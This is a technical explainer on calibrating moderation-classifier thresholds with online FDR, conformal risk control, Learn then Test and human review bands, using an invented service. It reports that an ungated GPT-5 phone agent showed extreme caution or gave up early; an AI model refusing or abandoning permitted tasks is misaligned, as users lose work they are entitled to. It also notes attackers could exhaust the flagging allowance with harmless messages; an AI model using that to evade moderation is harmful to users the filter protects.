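Benjamini-Hochberg sets its cut-off using all of the day's p-values, but a chatbot has to decide about each message immediately. Online FDR methods set a cut-off for each message based on the decisions so far. Most of them build on alpha-investing, in which the service starts with a small error allowance, uses some of it on every test, and gains more whenever it flags a message.

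Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, explain one such method, LORD++. If a_j is the p-value cut-off for message j, the method keeps

(a_1 + a_2 + … + a_t) / max(1, number of flags so far) ≤ α.

The sum in the numerator estimates how many false flags there would be if every message were harmless. Each flag after the first adds an allowance of α, which the method spreads over later messages using a fixed sequence of non-increasing weights that add up to 1.

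The choice of weights matters most when harm is rare. Suppose the weights are proportional to 1/j², where j counts the messages since a flag, and α is 10%. Ignoring any allowance left over from earlier flags, the cut-off is 6.1% for the first message after a flag, 0.061% for the tenth, and less than 0.01% for the 25th. With 10,000 calibration messages, no p-value can be that small. If about 24 messages pass without another flag, the service can never flag anything again, because only a new flag would raise the cut-off. Weights that fall more slowly postpone this, as does a larger calibration set.

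Even when the method works as intended, it is far more likely to flag a harmless message that arrives just after a correct flag than the same message an hour later. Attackers could exploit this by sending many harmless messages to use up the allowance before sending a harmful one.

The variant SAFFRON estimates how many of the null hypotheses are true, meaning how many messages are harmless, and so wastes less of the allowance when many messages are harmful. It saves little on a service where 99.5% of messages are harmless. LORD++ and SAFFRON both need the p-values of harmless messages to be independent of all the others, which is doubtful for messages in the same conversation. Variants for messages that depend on their neighbours limit the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of false flags divided by the expected number of flags. The method e-LOND allows any dependence. A fixed calibration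 set also makes p-values dependent, but Angelopoulos and colleagues note that they become independent if the service adds each message to the calibration data after testing it. This works only while all the messages are exchangeable, so the service has to keep harmful ones out of the calibration data.

Lu and colleagues add feedback from reviewers. Once a reviewer confirms that a flagged message was harmful, its a_j no longer needs to count as a possible false flag, and the method can use that amount again. This also works when verdicts come late or cover only flagged messages, as they usually do in moderation. On the invented service, correct flags make up only 0.3% of messages, so feedback would recover about 0.3% of the allowance if the cut-offs were roughly constant. It should help more where harm is common, as in a stream that another classifier has already filtered.

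For a service with a million messages a day, a simpler approach is probably better. The operator runs Benjamini-Hochberg on yesterday's traffic, uses the resulting threshold today, and checks the share of false flags against reviewers' verdicts. The formal guarantee no longer holds when the amount of harm changes overnight, but every message on a given day faces the same threshold.

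## Limiting missed harm with conformal risk control

The family-wise and false-discovery methods limit false flags, and the number of misses then depends on the classifier. Conformal risk control (CRC) can limit misses instead. The operator decides what share of harm the service may miss, say 5%, and CRC finds the highest thresholds that stay within that limit on average. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proved that this works for any classifier, however its scores are distributed, as long as lowering the thresholds can never make the chosen error worse.

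### The selection rule

CRC turns one dial, λ. Turning it up loosens the thresholds. Each harmful calibration example i has a loss L_i(λ), which for now is 1 if the message goes unflagged and 0 if any category flags it. The loss has to meet three conditions (plus a technical one about continuity):

- It has a known maximum B, here 1.
- It never rises as the dial goes up.
- At the top of the dial, no example's loss exceeds the limit α.

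With n examples, CRC picks the lowest λ for which

(L_1(λ) + L_2(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The left side is the average loss after adding one imaginary example with the worst possible loss. If the next harmful message is exchangeable with the n examples, its expected loss at this setting is at most α.

The method adds one imaginary harmful example and counts it as a miss. With 400 real harmful examples and a 5% limit, (misses + 1)/401 must be at most 5%, which allows 19 misses. With 40 examples, it allows one. With 18 or fewer, the imaginary miss alone exceeds the limit, since 1/19 is 5.3%, and the service has to flag everything.

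For a loss that is always 0 or 1, CRC gives the same threshold as ordinary conformal prediction and Sandireddy's rule for fire detectors. CRC also works for losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of a message's categories that the classifier missed.

To prove this, suppose we knew the next harmful message's loss at every setting, as we do for the n examples. We could then find the lowest setting at which all n + 1 losses average at most α. Because the messages are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is at most α. In practice we don't know the next message's loss. CRC uses the worst-case value B instead, so it never picks a lower setting than the one we would have found. Since the loss never rises as the setting increases, the expected loss stays within α.

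### One calibration set

The 5% limit, like the guarantee for conformal p-values, holds only on average over calibration sets. On the invented service, with the same threshold in every category, 95% of calibration sets give results in these ranges:

| Harmful examples | Misses allowed | True miss rate | Harmless messages flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 0 | 0.1% to 18% | 0.4% to 50% |
| 40 | 1 | 0.6% to 13% | 0.8% to 24% |
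| 400 | 19 | 3.1% to 7.3% | 2.1% to 6.5% |
| 4,000 | 199 | 4.3% to 5.7% | 3.1% to 4.4% |

With 400 examples, the true miss rate is above 5% for almost half of the possible calibration sets. This is why CRC can work with 19 examples when the zero-miss test needs 59: that test makes a claim about the one threshold in use, with 95% confidence. Nineteen examples are enough for the theorem, but a threshold that may flag anything from 0.4% to 50% of harmless messages is hardly usable. A few hundred examples seem a sensible minimum. (Other methods keep the miss rate within the limit with a chosen probability, at the price of looser thresholds.)

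### One dial for ten categories

CRC as described has one dial, and the service has ten thresholds. The operator can tie them together:

1. In each category, use the harmless sample to find the threshold that flags a given share q of harmless messages.
2. Use the same q in all ten categories. This q is the dial, and raising it lowers all ten thresholds at once.
3. For each harmful example, find the smallest q at which at least one category flags it.
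4. Sort these values. With 400 examples and a 5% limit, set q to the 20th-largest, which leaves 19 examples unflagged.

The third step accounts for overlap between categories. A message that three categories would catch still gets only one value of q, the one at which the first of them catches it. The operator doesn't need to know whether the categories tend to miss the same messages, because the count already includes that effect. The harmful examples are not used to set the scale, so the guarantee is exact for a sample of any size, unlike the one for *Max-Rank*.

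On the invented service, with enough examples for the thresholds to settle, different miss limits give these results:

| Miss limit | Threshold | Harmless messages flagged | Per day | Misses a day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.674 | 17.5% | 174,600 | 50 | 3% |
| 5% | 2.355 | 3.65% | 36,300 | 250 | 12% |
| 10% | 2.718 | 1.30% | 13,000 | 500 | 26% |
| 20% | 3.158 | 0.32% | 3,200 | 1,000 | 56% |

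CRC does not limit the false alarms in the third column. Tightening the miss limit from 10% to 5% adds about 93 false alarms for every additional harmful message caught, and tightening it from 5% to 1% adds about 690. An operator who starts from a miss limit should work out these ratios before committing to it, just as one who starts from a false-alarm limit should check how many harmful messages would be missed.

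The categories don't have to share the same q. The thresholds can follow any path as long as none of them rises as the dial goes up. Suppose the operator always gives the self-harm categories four times the q of the others, and each group has 1,250 harmful messages a day. With the same 5% limit overall, the service then misses 1.8% of self-harm messages and 6.1% of the rest, and it flags 4.9% of harmless messages instead of 3.65%. The operator has to fix the path before looking at the harmful calibration examples. A joint search like that of Son and colleagues could choose the path, as long as the search runs on separate data.

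### Which loss to limit

The loss used so far counts a harmful message as missed only if no category flags it. For items with several labels, Angelopoulos and colleagues instead use the share of true labels that the classifier missed. They tested this loss on a set of photographs covering 80 kinds of object, with one threshold for all 80. With 4,000 photographs for calibration and a 10% limit, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.96%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

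The two losses can lead to very different thresholds. In the earlier case, every harmful message is both hateful and violent. If the two categories miss messages independently, limiting the share of missed categories to 5% means that each category can miss 5% of harmful messages, which puts its threshold at 2.355. But if only completely unflagged messages count as misses, each category can miss about 22%, because 22% of 22% is about 5%. The thresholds then rise to 3.24, and each category flags 0.06% of harmless messages instead of 0.93%. Limiting missed categories is worth the extra false alarms only if the response depends on which category is flagged, as with the helpline number.

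A third loss counts the harm let through as a share of all traffic. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses it for agents that operate a phone. A model scores the risk of each proposed tap or swipe before it happens. CRC sets the threshold above which the system stops the action and has a second model decide what to do. The loss is 1 if an action is harmful and goes ahead, and 0 otherwise, so harmless actions count in the average.

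This makes the limit very easy to meet when harm is rare. On the invented service, only 0.5% of messages are harmful, so a service with no classifier stays within a 1% limit while missing all 5,000 harmful messages a day. To match a 5% miss rate, the limit would have to be 0.025% of traffic. CRC would then need at least 3,999 randomly chosen messages to set any threshold other than one that flags everything, and only about 20 of those messages would be harmful.

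Feng and colleagues' gate may well be useful, but meeting the harm limit is poor evidence of it, because two agents without a gate also stayed below the limit. On 150 deliberately harmful phone tasks, ungated GPT-5 had a harm rate of 0.40% and ungated AutoGLM had 3.58%, both below the 5% target that Feng and colleagues use in their tests of the system's components. They attribute GPT-5's low rate to extreme caution or giving up early. GPT-5 met the goal in 37.5% of tasks, compared with 79.8% for their system.

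The paper's formula limits harmful actions that go ahead as a share of all proposed actions, including those the gate stopped. A 1% limit therefore doesn't guarantee, as the paper claims, that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. If the gate stopped half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of those that went ahead could be harmful. For a moderation service, the simplest remedy is to calibrate on harmful messages only, so that the limit applies to the miss rate.

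### Rare categories

Even a proper miss rate is an average over categories. Suppose that 50 of the service's 5,000 harmful messages a day concern self-harm, and that the classifier recognises them poorly, giving them an average score of 1 instead of 4. With a 5% limit and a single threshold for all categories, CRC sets that threshold at about 2.27. The service then misses 45 of the 50 self-harm messages and 205 of the other 4,950. The total is 250 out of 5,000, which meets the 5% limit.

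Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020), in *Knowing what you know*, produced the same effect in a simulation. One class made up 70% of the data and was easy to recognise, while three harder classes made up 10% each. With a 10% error limit, standard conformal prediction made almost no errors on the large class but exceeded the limit on the other three. If it made no errors on the large class, it could get a third of the remaining examples wrong and still meet the limit overall.

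The usual fix is to calibrate each category separately, using its own threshold and harmful examples. The average miss rate is then at most 5% in every category. This requires at least 19 harmful examples per category, or 190 for ten categories, and far more in practice. If the service calibrates each of its four groups on 40 examples, it flags 6.7% of harmless messages on average, compared with a little over 4% if it pools the same 160 examples. Small samples raise the average because thresholds that are too low by chance add more false alarms than thresholds that are too high prevent. With 400 examples per group, the average falls to about 3.9%, close to the 3.65% that unlimited data would give.

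Separate calibration can't make up for a bad classifier, however. To catch 95% of self-harm messages whose scores average 1, the service would need a threshold of −0.645, which flags 74% of harmless messages. The operator would at least see that the classifier does poorly on self-harm. With the pooled limit, nobody would see this without counting the missed self-harm messages.

Cauchois and colleagues try a subtler fix, in which the threshold depends on the item. A model first predicts how low the true label's score is likely to be for that item, and a conformal step then corrects the prediction so that the overall guarantee holds. In the simulation, this spread the errors more evenly over the classes without returning noticeably more labels. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, it improved coverage by 3 to 5 percentage points in the regions of the data where coverage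 was worst. For about 2% of the photographs, however, it returned all 1,000 classes. This is a reasonable way to express uncertainty about a hard photograph, but the equivalent in moderation is to flag a harmless user in every category. The more even coverage is also only an experimental result. The guarantee still applies only on average, because no useful method can promise the same error rate for every item without strong assumptions about the data.

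### Sets that model how labels depend on each other

Conformal risk control (CRC) with a single adjustable parameter does not need a model of how categories overlap. Other conformal methods model this overlap because they aim to predict a message's whole combination of labels correctly, and ten categories allow 1,024 combinations.

Cauchois and colleagues describe the plausible combinations with two sets of labels. The inner set has only labels that surely apply, and the outer set has every label that might. With probability at least 1 − α, every label in the inner set is correct and the outer set contains every true label. This would suit moderation quite well, because the service could act automatically on the inner set, send the message to reviewers if the outer set contains more labels, and leave the message alone if the outer set is empty.

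To use the dependence between labels, they arrange the labels in a tree and score each combination y of labels for a message x by

s(x, y) = Σ φ_k(y_k, x) + Σ ψ_kl(y_k, y_l).

The first sum measures how well each label fits the message on its own. The second runs over pairs of labels that are neighbours in the tree, and adds more for pairs that tend to occur together. The tree is chosen by estimating how much one label reveals about another once the classifier's scores are known. It lets the computer find both sets without checking every combination of labels. The guarantee holds even if the tree is wrong, and a better tree only makes the sets smaller.

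They tested this on 200,000 simulated items with five labels, where hidden factors made the labels depend on each other, and aimed to be right 80% of the time. Both their tree method and a simpler one that ignored the dependence met the target on average. But the tree method had at least an 80% chance of being right for 75% of the items, compared with 60% for the simpler method. On photographs with 20 kinds of object, the tree method again had more even coverage, with sets of about the same size. A version that used only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, not its scores, returned sets too large to be useful.

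Inner and outer sets work badly for labels that exclude each other. If a message is either a threat or a joke, and the classifier can't distinguish the two, the inner set contains neither label and the outer set contains both, so the two sets together also allow "both" and "neither". Cauchois and colleagues split on two such labels and give separate inner and outer sets for each case. This reduced the number of combinations for more than half of the photographs, in the best case to a quarter.

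Tyagi and Guo (2024), in *Multi-label Classification under Uncertainty*, arrange combinations of labels in a tree, with similar combinations on the same branch. Starting from the top, they test whether each branch could contain the true combination, and drop every combination on the branches they reject. They divide the permitted error among the layers of the tree, either equally, as in a Bonferroni correction, or in proportions tuned on extra data.

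All the methods compared met their targets on simulated data, photographs of scenes and yeast genes. On the simulated data and photographs, treating each label separately gave larger sets than the tuned tree. But a much simpler method, which treats every combination in the data as its own class, did about as well as the tuned tree restricted to those same combinations. This may be because few combinations occur in practice. The yeast data contained only 16 of the 16,384 possible. The simple method can never return a combination it hasn't seen, which is a weakness in moderation, where an unfamiliar mix of harms may be the one that matters. A second version of the tree can return unseen combinations because it gives them the test result of the branch above. This produces smaller sets than adding every unseen combination to each set.

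None of these tests used moderation data. For 99.5% of the invented service's messages, the correct combination is "no labels", so a method that always returned two empty sets would satisfy a 1% error limit while missing every harmful message. As with the third loss above, the operator has to calibrate on harmful messages for the guarantee to cover misses. If the service only needs to decide whether to flag a message, one dial is enough and much simpler.

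### Why the false share of flags is different

CRC can limit false alarms too, with the dial turned the other way. With 10,000 harmless messages and a 1% limit, it allows 99 of them to be flagged in at least one category, which is the highest-rank method again. It can't directly limit the false share of flags, however, because that share can move in either direction as thresholds loosen. Take a message with four flags, which appear one after another as the thresholds fall:

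| Flags | Newest flag | False share | Highest share so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | False | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Correct | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | Correct | 33% | 100% |
| 4 | False | 50% | 100% |

For CRC, the cautious direction is now towards stricter thresholds, so the false share would have to fall steadily from the bottom row to the top, but it doesn't. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when losses aren't monotone, the expected loss under CRC's selection rule can come arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever the limit.

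They offer two repairs. The first replaces each example's loss with its worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, as shown in the last column of the table. CRC's guarantee then holds exactly, but if the first flag is wrong, the loss counts as 100% no matter how many correct flags follow, so the thresholds may be far too strict. The second applies the same correction to the average loss over all examples. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains that this avoids assuming the worst for every example, but that the guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit.

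*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) examines why the original proof relies on monotone losses. Monotone losses make the chosen setting stable, meaning that leaving out one example can't push the choice in the risky direction, and this stability is enough to control the expected loss. A method for another kind of loss could therefore keep the guarantee if someone can show that its choice is stable in some other way.

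Changing the system can sometimes make the loss monotone. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) aims to limit the share of unwanted videos in a user's recommendations, using data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Removing suspicious videos shortens the list, so the unwanted share can rise if some of the removed videos were fine. The method therefore fills the gaps with videos the user has already watched, which keeps the list the same length. The unwanted share then cannot rise, provided the replacements are safe. They aren't always safe, since over 8% of the users studied reported a video on a second viewing that they hadn't reported on the first.

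These replacements have no obvious equivalent in a moderation queue. An operator who cares about precision could apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the daily queue, or use CRC to limit the number of false flags per message, which moves in only one direction as the threshold rises.

### A less cautious version

CRC assumes the worst possible loss for the next message, which is often too pessimistic and leaves part of the error limit unused. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to use that part.

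This method adds each possible next message to the n calibration examples. It then holds out each of the n + 1 messages in turn, calibrates on the rest, and adds up the held-out losses. CRC's guarantee requires this total to be at most (n + 1)α. If the total is lower, the method divides the difference equally among the messages as extra allowed loss, then lowers the dial as far as it can without exceeding these allowances for any possible next message. The resulting setting is never more cautious than CRC's, and the guarantee still holds. The calculation can be repeated from the new setting, with smaller gains each time.

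They tested this on small photographs, where the classifier could answer with one class, a group of five classes, or all 100. With 50 calibration photographs and a 15% limit, conformal risk control had an average loss of 14.21%, and its average answer covered 10.77 classes. After 500 rounds, the loss was 14.95% and the average answer covered 8.92 classes, 17% fewer. In every setting they tried, the first 50 rounds produced at least 95% of the gain.

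The improvement can't be larger than the gap between the limit and the loss that CRC already reaches. When each harmful message is either caught or missed, and no two have the same score, CRC's expected miss rate is the number of allowed misses plus one, divided by n + 1. With 400 examples and a 5% limit, that is 4.99%, which leaves almost nothing to gain. The gap is widest when the sample is just too small to allow another miss. With 38 examples, CRC allows no misses, and the expected miss rate is only 2.6%. Labelling one more harmful message allows one miss and raises the expected rate to exactly 5%.

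## Meeting several limits at once

Most operators want to limit both misses and false alarms, but there may be no thresholds that meet both limits. Suppose the invented service must miss at most 5% of harmful messages and flag at most 1% of harmless ones across all categories. To meet the miss limit, it needs a threshold of 2.355 or lower, which flags at least 3.65% of harmless messages. To meet the false-alarm limit, it needs a threshold of 2.806 or higher, which misses at least 11.6% of harmful ones.

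Giving each group its own threshold doesn't solve the problem. If harm is spread evenly over the four groups, equal thresholds are the best choice. When four-fifths of the harm was hate or harassment, searching for the four thresholds together reduced misses to 8.5% under the 1% limit, which is still too many. For 95% of harmful messages to score above a threshold of 2.806, their mean score must be 1.645 above it, so the mean would have to rise from 4 to about 4.45. Retraining might achieve that. Otherwise the operator has to relax a limit or have people decide the uncertain cases.

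A limit on the false share of flags can be infeasible too. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, study when a system can safely use a simple model in place of a complex one, and their condition carries over to moderation. If a share π of messages is harmful and at most a share α of flags may be false, some threshold must satisfy

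recall / false-alarm rate ≥ (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα).

On the invented service, if half the flags may be false, the right side is 199. An operator who also wants 95% recall can therefore flag at most 0.48% of harmless messages, and the mean for harmful messages would have to be about 4.68. The area under a curve doesn't determine whether limits are feasible, because feasibility depends on a single point of the curve. Uddin and colleagues derive an area of 0.76 that guarantees a feasible threshold in one of their settings, yet they found a usable threshold with an area of 0.57.

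### Testing whole sets of thresholds

Even when limits are feasible, a set of thresholds that meets them on the calibration data may have been lucky. *Learn then Test* deals with this by treating each set of thresholds as a hypothesis to test:

1. List the candidate sets of thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each candidate and each limit, compute a p-value for the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the limit.
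3. Give each candidate the largest of its p-values.
4. Correct for the number of candidates, for example with Bonferroni, and keep the candidates that pass.

If a candidate makes k errors on n examples and the limit is α, the p-value is the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and error rate α is at most k. A small p-value means that so few errors would be unlikely if the true error rate were at or above the limit.

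Suppose the invented service relaxes its limits to 10% misses and 3% false alarms. Any threshold between 2.428 and 2.718 now meets both. The operator has 400 harmful and 10,000 harmless examples and tries five thresholds, each used in all ten categories. These are typical results:

| Threshold | Misses among 400 | Flags among 10,000 harmless | p-value, misses | p-value, false alarms | Larger p-value |
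| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.40 | 22 | 324 | 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2.45 | 24 | 283 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2.50 | 27 | 246 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| 2.55 | 29 | 214 | 0.036 | < 0.001 | 0.036 |
| 2.60 | 32 | 185 | 0.10 | < 0.001 | 0.10 |

If the operator accepts a 5% chance of keeping a bad candidate, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 1% for each of the five candidate thresholds. None passes, although four of them actually meet both limits.

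The binomial formula works for errors that either happen or don't. For losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, *Learn then Test* uses the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value. If R is the average loss, this is the smaller of

exp(−n × h(min(R, α), α)) and e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ nR, rounded up),

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). It is valid for any such loss but more cautious. For misses at a threshold of 2.50, it gives 0.041 instead of 0.015.

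#### What the correction is for

The Bonferroni correction earlier divided a false-alarm limit among ten categories. Here it divides the 5% among candidates, because each candidate gives the operator another chance of picking thresholds that only look good. An operator with 500 candidate thresholds therefore needs the correction even for one category. Ten categories with a single candidate need no correction, because a harmless message flagged in any category already counts as one error.

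Adding limits doesn't require a correction either. If a candidate breaks the miss limit, its largest p-value can be below 5% only when its p-value for misses is also below 5%, which happens at most 5% of the time.

More limits need more data, though, because a candidate threshold has to pass every test. Suppose the 400 harmful examples are split equally among the four groups, and each group has its own 10% miss limit. A threshold of 2.50 would then pass only if it missed at most four of the 100 examples in each group. It would pass in about one in 700 calibration sets, even though its true miss rate is 6.7% in every group.

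With 95% probability, all the candidates that pass meet all their limits. The operator can therefore choose among them by any other criterion, such as the fewest misses, even using the same data. Unlike conformal risk control, Learn then Test can also directly limit the share of flags that are false.

*Learn then Test* also gives an example with two thresholds and two limits, for a classifier of small photographs. One threshold rejects photos unlike the training data, and may wrongly reject at most 5% of ordinary photos. The other determines how many possible classes the classifier returns, and the true class may be missing for at most 1% of the accepted photos. The search covered about a million pairs of thresholds and used 8,000 calibration photos. Over repeated splits of the data, the chosen pair broke a limit 10% of the time, which was the error probability the researchers had allowed.

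### Keeping the search affordable

A joint search over ten thresholds can involve ten trillion combinations. If a Bonferroni correction divided the allowed 5% chance of error among them, a candidate could miss at most two of 400 harmful examples and still pass a 10% miss limit. If there were only one candidate, it could miss up to 29.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the 5% among the candidates. The operator puts the candidates in order before seeing the calibration data, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. If the order in the example is 2.50, 2.55, 2.60, 2.45, 2.40, the first two pass and the third fails, so the operator can use 2.50 or 2.55. A bad order can leave the operator with no usable threshold. Testing upwards from 2.40, for example, would stop at the first candidate, because 2.40 breaks the false-alarm limit.

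Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction for multiple tests because it stops at the first failure. Uddin and colleagues cite it to justify their search, but their algorithm continues past failures and accepts the first threshold that passes. This gives it several chances to pass by luck, so the guarantee they state doesn't follow from fixed-sequence testing.

*Learn then Test* offers two variants for when the best order for testing candidates is unclear. In the first, the operator starts from several points in the list and divides the 5% among them. In the second, sequential graphical testing, every candidate starts with a share of the 5%, and when a candidate passes, its share goes to its neighbours.

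*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) splits the calibration data in two to find a good order. It uses the first part to find the candidates that no other candidate beats on every measure, and orders them by estimated p-value, lowest first. It then runs fixed-sequence testing on the second part. For a moderation service, this would discard any set of thresholds with both more misses and more false alarms than another set, without using up any of the 5%.

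The Pareto Testing paper evaluates the method on five text-classification tasks, each with 6,480 candidate settings, where the goal was to save computation without losing much accuracy. Methods that picked the setting that needed the least computation while meeting the accuracy-loss limit on the calibration data broke that limit in more than the permitted 10% of runs. Pareto Testing stayed within the 10% and needed less computation than the other methods that offer a guarantee.

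In a more recent medical example, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, look for important sentences that a language model left out of a summary. Their system shows a sentence to the clinician if it passes two thresholds, one for importance and one for how likely the summary is to have omitted it. They wanted at most 15% of true omissions to go unshown, on average per document, with 95% confidence. To choose the thresholds, they ordered 441 pairs from permissive to strict and used fixed-sequence testing. The average share of omissions left unshown was between 2.0% and 10.4% on the five datasets, well within the limit, but clinicians had to look at 26% to 72% of the source sentences. A search without a guarantee would have needed less review on every dataset, in one case only two-fifths as much.

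Bedi and colleagues also tried calibrating only the importance threshold and adding the other threshold afterwards. The share of omissions not shown rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, above the limit on all five datasets. A moderation team could make the same mistake by calibrating its thresholds and later requiring a second classifier to agree before flagging anything. The new condition can only add misses, so the team has to recalibrate the whole rule.

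(If all the limits concern errors that shrink as the same dial turns up, such as a separate miss limit for each category, conformal risk control can handle them by taking the most cautious setting. Bai and Ramdas have extended their less cautious version to several such losses at once, with a separate account of the unused allowance for each.)

### When no candidate passes

An empty result may mean that the limits are infeasible, that the calibration set is too small, or that the order was bad. With limits of 5% and 1%, the invented service would get an empty result however much data it collected. With limits of 10% and 3%, a threshold of 2.50 passes about two times in three with 400 harmful examples, but fewer than one time in five with 100. An operator can tell these cases apart from the estimated rates. If a candidate is well within both limits on the calibration data but fails the test,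 more examples will probably help, though the operator should run the next test on fresh data.

The service also needs a plan for when no threshold meets all the limits. In that case, Bedi and colleagues' system shows the clinician the full source text. The equivalent in moderation would be to send every message to a reviewer, which no large service can do. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) is stricter. It holds that a system for reading financial documents isn't qualified to run on its own if no threshold meets all the limits, and that nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. That seems right for moderation too, at least for limits on grave harm. A team can still change a limit that it set carelessly, but it should do so openly in the error budget and then test again on new data.

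### Budgets for interventions

In *MultiRisk*, Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoid a search over combinations by putting the scores in order of priority. The system compares each score with its threshold in that order. The first score above its threshold determines what the system does, such as refusing to answer or adding a warning. If no score is above its threshold, the user gets the original reply.

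Each intervention has a cost and a budget. If S_j is the j-th score, t_j its threshold and V_j the cost of the j-th intervention, the system must keep

E[V_j if S_1 ≤ t_1, …, S_(j−1) ≤ t_(j−1) and S_j > t_j; otherwise 0] ≤ budget_j.

The method minimises the expected loss from the replies it lets through while keeping each intervention within its budget. Lowering a threshold stops more replies, so fewer get through, but it uses more of that intervention's budget. The best first threshold is therefore the lowest one its budget allows. With the first threshold fixed, the same reasoning gives the second, and then the third.

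The simple version of the method sets these thresholds directly from the calibration data, and on small samples it can go far over budget. The full version uses the imaginary worst-case example from conformal risk control. It also allows for errors in earlier thresholds by calculating each later threshold as if the earlier ones were slightly higher. This is necessary because a first threshold that is too high sends more replies to the second check, which can push that check over budget.

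Joshi and colleagues prove that each intervention's expected cost on the next message then stays within its budget. The proof requires essentially the same conditions as conformal risk control, applied to every budget, and this guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. Under further conditions, including continuous scores, the unused part of each budget shrinks in proportion to 1/(n + 1). With 500 calibration examples and three interventions that each cost between 0.5 and 1, at most about 0.035 of the third budget goes unused.

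#### The experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF

The test used Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to answer questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Llama Guard 3 supplied two scores. One averaged its probabilities for violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and the other did the same for non-violent crime, defamation and privacy. A third score measured Alpaca's uncertainty about its answer. If any score was above its threshold, the system replied "Sorry, I can't answer that."

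The costs were a reward model's ratings of how unhelpful each refusal and each original answer was. Joshi and colleagues used 500 examples for calibration and 500 for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They varied one budget at a time from 10% to 50% of the maximum cost while keeping the other two at 10%. The baseline was Learn then Test with a Bonferroni correction, at three settings.

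Both versions of MultiRisk kept all three costs close to their budgets, and the answers they let through had a lower total cost than the baseline's. The paper shows this in graphs without giving the size of the gain. Part of the gain probably comes from the baseline's use of Bonferroni, since fixed-sequence testing would have been less cautious. Learn then Test also aims for a stronger guarantee, which holds with a chosen probability for the calibration set in use.

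Joshi and colleagues misleadingly call the first two budgets safety constraints. The budgets cap the unhelpfulness caused by refusals, so a tighter budget for violent content means fewer refusals and more violent content let through. The experiment also scored what got through by unhelpfulness, so it doesn't show how much harm the system missed.

A moderation service could choose more suitable penalties. Suppose the invented service uses one score per group and assigns a penalty of 1 for stopping a harmless message or letting a harmful one through, and no penalty for stopping a harmful one. Each message counts only towards the first group that stops it, so four budgets of 0.25% add up to an any-category false-alarm rate of about 1%. The thresholds come out at about 2.81, with about 580 misses a day, much like the highest-rank method. This is the fewest misses that the four budgets allow,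 but the method doesn't limit misses, and 580 is more than twice what a 5% miss limit permits.

### A band for human review

If a single threshold can't meet both limits, two thresholds per category can. The system blocks a message if any category is at or above its upper threshold. If none is, but some category reaches its lower threshold, a person decides. The rest go through. With thresholds of 2.355 and 2.806, a day on the invented service looks like this:

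| | Blocked | Sent to review | Allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 9,950 | 26,387 | 958,663 |
| Harmful | 4,420 | 330 | 250 |

The automatic decisions now meet both limits, but reviewers have to read about 26,700 messages a day, of which only 1.2% are harmful. If each reviewer checks 100 messages an hour for eight hours, the service would need 34 reviewers with one person checking each message, or 101 with three, by the formula that Tonneau and colleagues use. With 20 reviewers and one check per message, the service could review 16,000 messages a day. The lower threshold would then have to rise to about 2.48, and the service would let 6.5% of harmful messages through.

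The same reviewers might do more good checking the 14,370 messages that the service blocks, because they could release most of the 9,950 harmless ones. This is about half the work, but it leaves the miss rate at 11.6% or slightly above. An operator whose miss limit was only a rough guess should consider this option. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a working system that finds low-quality content but blocks nothing automatically. The system passes low-scoring items, sends everything else to people, and sets its one threshold by a limit on misses.

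A band also makes the thresholds easier to calibrate, because automatic misses depend only on the lower thresholds and automatic blocks only on the upper ones. The operator can set the lower thresholds on harmful examples and the upper ones on harmless examples, without searching over pairs. However, requiring high confidence that the limits hold sends more harmless messages to review. Suppose the operator has 400 harmful and 10,000 harmless examples and wants 95% confidence that both limits hold. If each limit gets half of the 5% error probability, the operator can allow up to 11 misses among the harmful examples and 80 blocks among the harmless ones. The lower threshold drops to about 2.1, and around 60,000 harmless messages a day go to review instead of 26,400. Having more harmful examples would reduce that number.

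#### Reviewers' mistakes

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) calculates errors and review load for bands like this one, but assumes that reviewers are always right. In the invented service, errors from the automatic decisions already reach both limits. If reviewers let through 20% of the harmful messages they see, the miss rate rises to 6.3%. If they wrongly block 2% of the harmless ones, the false-alarm rate rises to 1.05%. To keep the whole system within the limits, an operator has to measure reviewers' error rates and allow for them.

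Those rates should come from messages inside the band, which may be harder to judge than average. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that in face recognition, reviewers were notably worse at telling two people apart when the algorithm had rated their photos as more similar. Moderators may well have the same problem with harmless messages that the classifier scores as harmful, since wording that misleads a classifier can also mislead a person.

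#### A band on mixed-language posts

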